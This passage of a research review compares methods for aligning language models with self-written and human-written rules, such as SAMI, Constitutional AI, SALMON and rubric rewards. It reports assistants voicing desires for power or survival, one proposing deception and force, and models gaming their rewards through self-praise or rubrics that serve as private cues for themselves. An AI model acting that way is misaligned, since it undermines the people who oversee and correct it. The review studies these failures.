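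After three iterations, the trained model beat the base model 66% of the time on helpful requests and 77% of the time on harmful ones. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's own instruction-tuned version, it won 54% and 57% of the time. Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI "aligns models better than instruction tuning" is too strong. With a second length correction, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct on helpful requests runs from 48% to 60%, so chance could explain that lead. The judge also compared the models only on how well they followed this constitution, while the developer had tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct for general use.

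Some of the published examples show a clear change. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model lists the tools, and the trained model suggests a locksmith. Others are less convincing. When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model offers one that is "detailed and insightful", the rule's exact words, but the recipe has no more detail than the base model's. Both models decline to give an actor's email address, and the trained model adds that this is not "within the scope of my constitution". Phrases like these make the constitution easy to identify, which is what training encourages. They may also sway a judge deciding which response follows the constitution. A handful of examples can't show how often this happened.

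### Weak and strong writers

The second experiment compared two rule writers and two target models on summaries of Reddit posts. Claude Opus was the strong writer and Mistral-7B-Instruct the weak one. The targets were the base versions of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each word. The rules covered conciseness and comprehensiveness. The win rates in the table come from the NeurIPS version of the paper by Fränken and colleagues, and each has a margin of error of five to six points.

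| Target and writer | Over base, iteration 1 | Over base, iteration 2 | Over base, iteration 3 | Over Mistral-7B-Instruct, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, weak writer | 28.8% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B, strong writer | 57.2% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, weak writer | 56.8% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, strong writer | 50.8% | 56.4% | 61.6% | 68.8% |

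By the third iteration, the choice of writer made no detectable difference to the win rate over the base model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without a stronger model, but the task was easy because the researchers had already named the qualities and the writers only had to define them. The weak writer's rule for conciseness was "Summaries should be brief and to the point, avoiding unnecessary details." Claude Opus wrote much the same rule in a sentence several times as long. A small model that can define conciseness may still not be able to identify which qualities matter in a less familiar task.

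SAMI comes closest to self-written rules when it trains Mistral 7B with the weak writer, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Training raised the base model's win rate against that writer from 25% to 47%, or roughly even. But the writer had been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the base model still benefited, through the rules, from the labour behind that tuning.

The improvement over iterations is hard to interpret. Each iteration starts again from the base model and trains it on responses from the previous iteration's model, but the amount of data also grows, from 256 examples in the first iteration to 512 in the second and 768 in the third. The later models may have done better because their training responses were better, or simply because they trained for longer. Using the same amount of data in each iteration would have separated these two effects.

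### Why Mixtral gained less than Mistral

With the weak writer's rules, Mistral reached a win rate of 71% over its base model, while Mixtral reached only 63% in the preprint by Fränken and colleagues, or 62% in the NeurIPS version. The researchers explain that the original Mixtral was harder to beat. Results under Claude's rules support this, since before any training Mixtral won 58% of comparisons with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral won 25%. Mixtral also had less left to learn, because it started with a stronger connection between constitutions and responses, at 0.19 on SAMI's estimate against 0.10 for Mistral.

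Part of the difference may come from faults in the original models that have little to do with the rules. In one example, the original Mistral repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit, while the trained version gives a normal summary. Almost any fine-tuning that stopped such loops would win comparisons with the original. If Mixtral looped less often, it would have gained less from training that stopped the loops, even if it learned just as much about following constitutions.

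The training recipe is another possible cause. All the models were trained with the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and Mistral and Mixtral had the same number of updates. The researchers used one optimiser (the procedure that computes the updates) for Mistral and another for the larger models. With Claude's rules, Mixtral was still improving in the third iteration, so more training might have let it catch up.

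The gap in the third iteration could also be due to chance. It is only about twice its standard error, and Mixtral was slightly ahead in the second iteration under the weak writer's rules.

These explanations have different implications for larger models. If a good starting model is harder to beat, win rates over the base model should shrink as models grow, even when the method works well. If the recipe suited Mixtral badly, better settings would restore the gains. Comparing both models against the same opponent is fairer. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, Claude's rules still improved Mixtral less than Mistral, by 11 points instead of 19.

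### Llama 3 70B

For the third experiment, Claude Opus wrote twenty rules for summaries and an opposite for each. Some concerned quality, such as being coherent or objective, but most concerned style, such as writing like a pirate, relying on emojis, or sounding Shakespearean, poetic or sceptical. Fränken and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on fifteen of the rules and held out the other five for testing. Those five were for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries. Each constitution combined two randomly chosen rules or their opposites. In a second version of the experiment, the model reasoned about how to apply the constitution before writing the summary.

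| Win rate over the base model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rules | 54.0% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Held-out rules | 63.0% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Trained rules, reasoning first | 67.6% | 63.6% | 68.8% |
| Held-out rules, reasoning first | 56.2% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

Fränken and colleagues round the final figures down to 60% on trained rules and 63% on held-out ones, or 68% and 67% with reasoning first. All four are clearly above chance. The margin of error is about six points, so the changes between iterations mean little. Two of the four rows show nearly their full gain after the first iteration.

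The model did about as well on the held-out rules as on the trained ones, so it had apparently learned to attend more to constitutions in general. In one published example, the constitution is to use as few words as possible, and the trained model writes a 12-word summary where the base model writes 32 words. In another, both models write in pirate language, but the base model consoles the unhappy poster, while the trained model summarizes the poster's story.

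However, the held-out rules were fairly similar to the trained ones. Practising humorous and sceptical summaries gives a model some preparation for sarcastic ones. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports a more demanding test. It trains models to reason about whatever constitution they receive, also without human-annotated data, and finds that the improvement extends to medical and financial rules from outside the training domains. It also finds that the trained models resist constitutions written to make them misbehave, even though training models to follow rules could make them more likely to follow harmful ones.

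#### What the 70B run leaves untested

Llama 3 70B wrote none of its rules, so the run doesn't show whether a model of that size can find good ones. The researchers also didn't repeat the comparison of weak and strong writers at 70 billion parameters. The result with Mixtral suggests a weaker writer might have done just as well, but most of these twenty rules were more unusual than "be concise".

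The only comparison was with the untuned base model. Meta had already released an instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which Fränken and colleagues recommend as a comparison for future work. That model would probably have been much harder to beat. In the second experiment, Mistral 7B won at least 70% of comparisons with its base model but lost slightly more often than it won against Mistral-7B-Instruct.

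The task was also narrow. Every prompt asked for a summary of a Reddit post, and the judge only had to say which summary followed the constitution better. This tests obedience reasonably well, but not whether the model became more useful. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) describes a later experiment that measured both, using Llama 3.1 8B trained on eight kinds of task, from coding to roleplay. When the judge saw the rules, it preferred the SAMI model 58% of the time over a model that had only been fine-tuned on good examples. When the judge simply chose the better response, no model had an advantage, with win rates between 49% and 51%.

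Govande also compared SAMI with plain fine-tuning on mathematics, which the 70B experiment did not do. He used Mistral 7B with two rules, one about thinking step by step and one about writing in LaTeX, a format for mathematical notation. SAMI raised accuracy on school-level problems by 1.1 points, while fine-tuning on the step-by-step responses raised it by 3.2. He attributes the difference to SAMI giving both rules equal weight, although only the first helps to solve problems. The same problem would affect any constitution that mixes important rules with trivial ones.

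One of Govande's failures is more hopeful for large models. He first had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B generate its own training responses, as SAMI was designed to work, but they gave too weak a signal, so he had to use the instruction-tuned version. SAMI can only strengthen a connection that already exists, and a larger base model is more likely to have one. A method that fails at 8 billion parameters on varied tasks might therefore work at 70 billion, but Fränken and colleagues tested the larger model only on summaries, where even Mistral 7B had succeeded.

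### Why training has to stop early

A model trained with SAMI for too long can lose what it had learned and start to produce what Fränken and colleagues call "gibberish". The formula helps explain why, since dividing all four probabilities in the tenant's table by a thousand leaves every ratio, and therefore the score, unchanged. Training can make both summaries far less likely without penalty, as long as each stays more likely under its own constitution. The lost probability goes to other texts, and the objective doesn't require those texts to make sense.

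RLHF has a similar problem, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Fränken and colleagues report that such a penalty complicated the algorithm and did not help in their first tests, so they kept training very short instead. They trained Mistral and Mixtral for two, four and six updates in the three iterations. They expected the more varied rules to allow longer training, so they trained Llama for four, eight and twelve. Because each iteration starts again from the base model, the final Llama is only twelve updates from the original.

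It is impressive that so little training measurably changed a model of that size. But the short training was also the main safeguard against gibberish, so it is risky to assume that more iterations would bring further gains. Restarting from the original model each time probably also helps, because damage to the parameters can't build up across iterations. Quirks in the responses could still build up, and three iterations are too few to show whether they do.

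### Self-written rules in larger models since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a run in 2025 or 2026 that fine-tunes a model of 30 billion parameters or more on rules it wrote itself. An experiment in *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and three other models wrote a new set of rules for each of 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support, then followed those rules in their responses. The models saw one set of rules by psychologists as an example, and a separate critic model scored their rules and responses and sent them back for revision. Averaged over the four models, this raised GPT-4's ratings for empathy by 8.4% over the best method without expert rules. However, the 70-billion-parameter model was only given the rules in its prompt and did not train on them.

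In *SIGMA*, Gatys and Cheng (2026) train a model on difficult situations it generates itself. The model also writes a rubric for each situation and judges its own responses during reinforcement learning. But the rules come from outside the model, in a Model Spec that sets out the desired behaviour. Gatys and Cheng found that the method depended on having a Spec that balances harmlessness with helpfulness.

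The largest model known to have trained on its own rules has 14 billion parameters. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. They gave three Qwen3 models a small set of prompts labeled harmful or harmless. Each model generated more prompts of both kinds and wrote a guideline for telling them apart. It then tested the guideline and revised it based on its mistakes, four times in all, and chose the version that scored best on another set of its own prompts. The labels on the original prompts were the main signal from outside the model.

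Wang and colleagues scored the models by averaging how often they avoided unsafe responses to harmful prompts and how often they answered harmless ones. With its own guideline in the prompt, Qwen3-14B rose from 74% to 94% on the WildJailbreak data set. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 400 of its own guided responses, it scored 88% without the guideline. It avoided unsafe responses to 94% of harmful prompts, up from 52% originally, but answered only 81% of harmless ones, down from 96%. Attacks tailored to the fine-tuned model still succeeded between 28% and 58% of the time.

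In the same study, each model also tried the others' guidelines, so writing rules can be judged separately from following them. Larger models were better at following rules. Averaged over all the guidelines, scores on WildJailbreak rose from 87% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 92% for the 14-billion-parameter model. But the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the best guideline for both data sets. It required models to refuse harmful requests even in fiction, while the 14-billion-parameter model made an exception for fiction with "critical reflection or ethical grounding", which an attacker can easily fake. Each model developed only one guideline per data set, so the smaller model's success may just have been luck. If the pattern is real, SAMI's result with Llama 3 70B is a poor guide to how well self-written rules would work at that size, because it measured only how well the model followed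 rules.

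## Human-written rules in large models

Most of what researchers know about rules in larger models comes from experiments with human-written rules. Like the SAMI run with Llama 3 70B, these experiments test how well a model applies rules, but some also compare models of several sizes.

### "Do what's best for humanity"

In the largest of these experiments, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn to behave well from one general rule, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They were concerned about assistants that avoid openly harmful answers but still talk as if they wanted power or feared being shut down. When they asked one assistant how it would protect something essential to its survival, its suggestions included deception and force. They studied only what assistants say, and did not assume the assistants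 want anything.

For comparison, the researchers first wrote specific rules, four for each of five traits. Three of the traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication. The other two were a tendency to take risks and insistence on an identity of the model's own. A language model generated questions likely to bring out each trait. The remaining steps followed Constitutional AI. An assistant with 6.4 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, a base model with 175 billion judged them by the rules, and a reward model was trained on the judgments.

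For the general version, the judge received rules about humanity instead. The researchers trained one reward model on the same questions and responses as before, and another on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. The "single" rule was nine rules with much the same meaning. Under one, the judge chooses the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race", and under another, the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

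The test had nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. One question is whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. A reward model is right if it scores "no" higher, so guessing would work about half the time. At 175 billion parameters, the general rules did nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. The general rules did worst on insistence on an identity, where the reward models were right nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. That is plausible, since a person given the same rule might not see the harm either.

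#### The jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters

Kundu and colleagues trained reward models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same data. Performance jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters rather than rising steadily with size, and the general rules appeared to work only at 175 billion. With the specific rules, the 52-billion-parameter model could recognise a stated desire for survival or power reasonably well, but it lagged on subtler traits, such as wanting to keep one's options open.

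The experiment didn't test whether a model needs 175 billion parameters to understand a general rule, because it varied only the size of the reward model. The same 175-billion-parameter judge read the rules and produced the labels every time, and the reward models never received the rules. The smaller reward models failed to learn a subtle pattern from the judge's labels. A 52-billion-parameter model might have done better with the rule in its prompt.

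The jump also depended on which assistant wrote the responses. Reward models trained with the specific rules showed no clear jump when a 175-billion-parameter assistant wrote them, because even the largest reward model never did very well. The smallest assistant's responses gave the best results, possibly because they were more varied and so gave the judge clearer differences to label. This result is unfavorable for self-improvement, where a large target model normally generates its own responses.

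For more ordinary harms, size mattered much less. On 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers agreed on which was more harmless, even the smaller reward models trained with the general rules did fairly well. The 175-billion-parameter model beat a reward model of the same size trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kundu and colleagues compare their result with an earlier Anthropic finding that moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid harmful output when told to do so, emerged at 22 billion parameters. They also note that in the original Constitutional AI experiments, which went up to 52 billion parameters, larger models were better at identifying harmful language. These studies measured different abilities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree on a threshold. Following an instruction in the prompt is probably easier than learning an unstated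 rule from examples. A model of 70 billion parameters falls between the sizes that Kundu and colleagues trained, and a current model of that size may be more capable than their largest one was.

#### Training an assistant with the general rules

The researchers then used their reward models to train assistants of 175 billion parameters. In one version, the reward model had also learned from 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant as helpful as one trained with the original Constitutional AI rules, and nearly as harmless. It was also much less likely to express a wish for power or survival.

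Part of this change was a general reluctance to express any preference. The assistants trained with the general rules answered "no" whenever the researchers asked whether they would make a given statement, across a broad set of questions about personality, politics and ethics. For example, when asked about welcoming immigrants, an assistant explained that people should decide such matters.

Without the human comparisons, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps and steadily less helpful. It still scored as the safest of the three assistants on an automatic measure of harmfulness, because evasive answers seldom contain anything harmful. The human labels were therefore important for keeping the assistant helpful and preventing evasiveness, even though they had nothing to do with the rules about humanity.

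### Dromedary and SALMON

Two projects in 2023 applied human-written rules to open models of about this size. In the first, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from the base version of Meta's LLaMA 65B. People supplied 16 rules, five worked examples and 195 prompts, fewer than 300 lines of text in total. The model then generated many more prompts, using those 195 as patterns.

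For each new prompt, the model received all the rules and worked examples, wrote down which rules applied, and then answered. In one worked example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the answers alone, without the rules or the notes, so that it would answer this way without being told to. They added a last round of fine-tuning because the answers were too short.

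On a benchmark where the model picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 77% to 85%, then fell to 83% after the training for longer answers. Most of the gain was in harmlessness, which rose from 71% to 91%, while helpfulness and honesty each rose by only two points. GPT-4 preferred Dromedary's answers to those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but not to those of ChatGPT. Dromedary also lost to Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so learning from a stronger model's answers evidently helped more than size and a good set of rules.

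The same group then added reinforcement learning. In this second project, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, used the base version of Llama 2 70B, 31 human-written rules and six worked examples. After a first stage much like Dromedary's, the model wrote two responses to each prompt and judged them under one rule at a time. The score for each rule was

log P(A) − log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model assigned to each response being better. The researchers averaged the score over both orders of presentation, because models can favour an answer for its position.

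The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model that takes the rules as input along with the response. Each training example included several rules, some of them reversed, so that "address the task efficiently" might become "avoid addressing the task". The rule with the largest difference in score determined which response counted as better. The reward model therefore had to use the rules instead of learning a fixed standard of quality, and the researchers could change what it rewarded by editing them.

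In early tests, the assistant learned to raise its score by giving vague advice instead of solutions, praising its own answers, and adding lessons nobody had asked for. Sun and colleagues wrote one new rule against each habit instead of collecting new human comparisons, and kept the same reward model. They found this markedly effective.

The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, up from 6.91 before reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 6.88 after training on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Sun and colleagues first trained Dromedary-2's reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public data and another 160,000 from a second public data set, although they list the assistant as using none. The reinforcement learning also rewarded longer answers, which GPT-4, the benchmark's judge, tends to favour.

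Even so, SALMON is some evidence against Lambert's view that Llama 2 was too unreliable to supply useful training data. Given human-written rules, Llama 2 70B judged its own responses well enough to improve on them. Neither project reports repeating its procedure with the improved model, so the gains come from a single pass.

Within two years, a model with a ninth of Dromedary-2's parameters had apparently reached about the same level through ordinary development as Dromedary-2 had with rules. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.46 on MT-Bench before any of the training in the STaPLe experiments, though GPT-4o was the judge, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Rules that lift a 2023 base model to the standard of its day may add little to a model that has already had modern instruction tuning.

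### Unfamiliar rules in newer models

Recent studies give instruction-tuned models rules that their developers never trained them on. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without further training. The model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each rule. If any rating is too low, it writes a critique and a revision. The rules are deliberately unusual. One is to include a historical parallel from outside the West.

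On one set of prompts, revising reduced the share of ratings that counted as violations from 10.4% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 13.8% to 7.7% for Mistral 7B, as judged by the full-sized GPT-4.1. All three sizes of GPT-4.1 tested improved, and the smallest improved most. Kundu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their experiments, but the two results are compatible because a capable model that follows the rules in its first draft leaves less to correct.

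Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of its own revised answers. Without the constitution in the prompt, the original model averaged 1.68 out of 5 for following the rules, and the fine-tuned model averaged 4.60. A model can therefore learn odd rules from its own corrections. However, repeating the critique and revision procedure with the fine-tuned model could give worse results than using the original. Bell and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model had learned to sound compliant, partly by mentioning the rules by name, and so no longer caught the real faults when it evaluated its own answers. If so, a second iteration would have relied on less accurate critiques.

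#### Training models to apply any rule

The same group's later method, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trains the target model to critique and revise its drafts. The model first learns the format from examples that GPT-4.1 helped to write. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge rewards it for revisions that improve on its draft and for drafts no worse than the original model's. The 125 training rules came from surveys of what people want from AI, and the tests used 16 other rules from the same sources. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model when prompted to critique and revise.

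| Target model | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate when both models revised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |

The two Olmo models offer the closest comparison of sizes here, and in the first column the larger one gains far more from training. Most of that difference disappears when both the trained and the original model revised their drafts, and the remaining 3.6 points are well within the margin of error. The original 32-billion-parameter model seems to have left many drafts unchanged when prompted, and training mainly taught it to revise more often. Tulu, with 8 billion parameters, has the highest win rate in both columns, so a model's earlier training may matter more than its size.

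In another experiment, which bears directly on self-improvement, the researchers repeated Tulu's reinforcement learning with the original Tulu as the judge. The model won 64.4% of comparisons after learning only the format, 79.7% after training with the original Tulu as judge, and 86.9% after training with a stronger judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain that the stronger judge did. The model still had help from GPT-4.1 in the first stage and from the people who wrote the rules.

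### Rules from the start of pretraining

The clearest recent case of a benefit that grows with scale comes from much smaller models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) introduced rules during pretraining rather than afterwards. The researchers wrote the constitution with several AI agents and based it on Anthropic's, so the rules were only partly human-written. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the training documents, relating each document to the constitution. The target model learned to predict both the documents and the comments. The researchers then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant speaks in the same voice as the comments.

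They trained one set of models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and another with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One test posed moral dilemmas in which an AI system can choose a risky action, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial so that patients keep access to the drug. The comments reduced risky choices by 2.2 percentage points in the smaller model and by 18.2 in the larger one, compared with ordinary pretraining followed by the same fine-tuning.

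It isn't clear that the extra parameters were responsible, because the training data grew fivefold while the model less than doubled in size. The researchers therefore describe the trend as one of pretraining budget. The comparison also includes only two model sizes, and the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

Other measures didn't show the same growth. On questions about what the constitution recommends, the gain was about 11 points at both sizes, though on the hardest of these questions it rose from about 6 points to 18. The improvement in resisting jailbreaks also stayed roughly constant. In dilemmas about corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by people, the larger model made the fewest risky choices when it had received no comments. A constitution about dignity, honesty and avoiding harm may not teach a model to defer to people, and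 could even give it reasons not to.

Fine-tuning was essential too. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with comments made only 2.8 points fewer risky choices than the one without. The gap widened to 18.2 points only after fine-tuning on conversations that matched the comments. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the value of such methods. This caution also applies to research on self-written rules, since a method that appears to do nothing at 1.7 billion parameters could still work in a better-trained model.

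### What carries over to self-written rules

A model that trains on its own rules has to interpret them, judge responses by them and change its behaviour accordingly. Experiments with human-written rules give good reason to expect that a model of 70 billion parameters can do all three. Llama 2 70B did them in 2023, and models of 7 to 32 billion parameters now learn to follow rules that are new to them.

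If large models can work from very general rules, however, they may have less need to write specific ones. A large model might get most of the benefit of STaPLe's thousands of narrow rules from a few broad ones that a person could write quickly. But detailed rules still gave Kundu and colleagues better control over particular traits, and a model has to interpret a broad rule for itself. Nobody has compared a large model's own detailed rules with a short human-written list on the same task.

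In nearly all of these experiments, people chose what the rules should address, which is a separate skill from writing them. Kundu and colleagues decided that talk of power and survival was a problem before writing rules about it. In SALMON, the researchers read the assistant's answers and noticed that it had begun to praise itself. The reward model was giving those answers high scores, and it had learned its standards largely from Llama 2 70B's own judgments. To write a rule against self-praise, Llama 2 70B would have had to identify as a fault something that its own judgments rewarded. Sun and colleagues suggest that a language model could in future summarise such patterns automatically. Trying this would be a useful test of self-written rules at 70 billion parameters, because people already know which three faults the model should find.

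## Model-written rules as reward signals

In SALMON, the reward model took the rules as input, so editing a rule changed which answers scored highly. Since 2025, many researchers have combined this idea with model-written rules. A language model writes a rubric (a list of criteria for one prompt), and a judge model checks each response against it. Reinforcement learning then trains the target model to score well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares 19 methods of this broad kind, 17 of them from 2025 or 2026. In the survey's scheme, a constitution states what matters for every prompt, and a rubric specifies what that means for a particular prompt.

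Rubrics must meet a harder requirement than STaPLe rules, which only need to lead to a better revision. A rubric has to keep separating good responses from bad ones while the target model learns to satisfy it.

### The rubric score

Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge decides whether the criterion holds (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score as

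R = [ Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|

which runs from 0 to 1. For the tenant's letter about the deposit, a model might write these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Angry draft | Calm revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount owed | 3 | No | Yes |
| Gives the legal deadline and the date it passed | 5 | No | No |
| Keeps a calm tone | 2 | No | Yes |
| Threatens the landlord | −2 | Yes | No |

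The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. The angry draft earns no points. The revision earns 3 points for the amount, 2 for the tone and 2 for making no threats, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58.

Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The target model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training compares each score R_i with those of the whole group:

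A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Responses with a positive A_i become more likely and the others less likely. A criterion that every response or no response meets does not affect this calculation. A useful rubric therefore has to suit the target model's current ability, which changes during training.

### Judges that write their own rules

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), which trains a judge to write rules for each query. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, first tested whether rules help a judge. On a set of difficult chat examples, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without rules and 75.9% with rules it had written itself. Keeping only the rules that had led to the right choice raised accuracy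 to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own rules and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the test's correct answers, so these figures show how much good rules can help but don't provide a way to find them.

SPCT uses known preferences to train a judge that writes its own rules. Given a query and one or more responses, the judge writes rules for that query, critiques the responses by those rules, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It does this several times. The researchers discard every attempt that gave the highest score to the wrong response, and they drop queries that the judge always gets right. For queries it keeps getting wrong, they can reveal the best response and ask again, though critiques written with this hint sometimes skip the reasoning. They then fine-tune the judge on the remaining attempts.

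In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the judge writes new rules, critiques and scores, and receives +1 if the best response has the highest score and −1 otherwise. The rules aren't rewarded directly, but training favours those that lead to the right ranking, much as STaPLe keeps a rule if it leads towards the reference answer.

#### More runs or a larger judge

A trained judge can score the same responses several times, using different rules each time, and add up the results. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to predict which scoring runs are reliable, so that only the half it rates more reliable counts. The table shows how often the 27-billion-parameter judge picked the best response, averaged over four test sets.

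| | All runs count | Better half count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 67.9% | – |
| 8 runs | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 runs | 71.0% | 72.8% |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.4%. Part of the gain from repeated runs only offsets the randomness that makes the runs differ. With that randomness switched off, a single run scored 69.9% when the judge wrote rules and 67.5% when it didn't. The rules therefore raised the score about as much as the extra runs did.

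The researchers then compared running a judge more times with using a larger judge, testing judges built from models of 16, 27, 236 and 671 billion parameters. On Reward Bench, one of the test sets, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0% with one run and 88.5% with 32 runs, comparable to the 671-billion-parameter judge. With the meta reward model, it beat the larger judges with eight runs and reached 90.4% with 32.

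This is good evidence that a mid-sized judge can make up for its size by writing several sets of rules. It is weaker evidence about size itself, because the 27-billion-parameter model came from Google and the others from DeepSeek, and the larger judges weren't run repeatedly. Running the smaller judge 32 times also takes far more computation than running the 671-billion-parameter model once, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each word.

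These judges are much larger than the 14-billion-parameter model that was trained to follow its own safety guideline. But they were trained only to rank responses, and Liu and colleagues leave training an assistant with them to future work. SPCT also depends on known preferences, so it makes better use of labels but still needs them.

### Target models that write their own rubrics

If the target model writes the rubric for its own answer, it can raise its score by writing criteria that any answer would meet. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, guard against this in a simple way. Their model writes a rubric and then an answer, and its reward has three parts:

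R = 0.3 · R_gold + 0.5 · R_self + 0.2 · R_format

The first part of the reward scores the answer against a ready-made rubric, the second scores it against the model's own rubric, and the third checks the format. The format score is highest for a rubric with ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen, which rules out a rubric with a single trivial item but not one with ten.

In one condition, the researchers dropped the ready-made rubrics from the reward. The table gives the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, calculated from their results.

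| Yu and colleagues: average of IFEval and IFBench | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Free reasoning, trained on ready-made rubrics | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| Rubric first, after imitating Gemini | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| Then rewarded by ready-made rubrics only | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| Then rewarded by its own rubrics only | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Then rewarded by both | 41.5 | 45.2 |

Here the model's own rubrics worked at least as well as the ready-made ones, which were also written by a model. With a third benchmark included, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 with its own rubrics, 56.8 with the ready-made ones and 57.9 with both, so the differences at that size are small.

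The condition still used a lot of outside signal. Before reinforcement learning, the target model was trained to imitate rubrics and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for 5,000 prompts. This step accounts for more of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement than the reinforcement learning does. The judge was a separate model that had learned from a larger one, with known preferences used as a filter.

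In the own-rubric condition, the model improved, but the rubrics it wrote became less useful to another model. Yu and colleagues had that other model use the rubrics to choose between responses. It chose correctly 71.7% of the time with rubrics from before reinforcement learning, 68.1% with rubrics from the own-rubric condition, and 74.6% with those from the ready-made condition. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to write private cues for itself and improved by following them more closely. The match between rubric and answer did rise on IFEval, from 58.9% to 69.0%, but it rose to 68.7% with ready-made rubrics alone. Closer adherence therefore doesn't explain why the model's own rubrics did slightly better.

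#### Several rounds of self-written rubrics

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe DR-Rubric, a method in which the model writing the rubric searches a collection of documents for up to ten steps. It notes the facts and common mistakes relevant to the prompt and turns them into a list of equally weighted criteria. In the tenant example, a model that had never learned the legal deadline might find it in the documents and put it in the rubric.

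In the bootstrap condition, the target model writes the rubrics, trains on them, and then writes new ones for the same 1,000 prompts. The table shows average reported scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on three research benchmarks and three multiple-choice exams.

| Who wrote the rubrics | Research | Exams |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The benchmarks' creators | 51.0 | 68.9 |
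| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The target model, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The target model, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The target model, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

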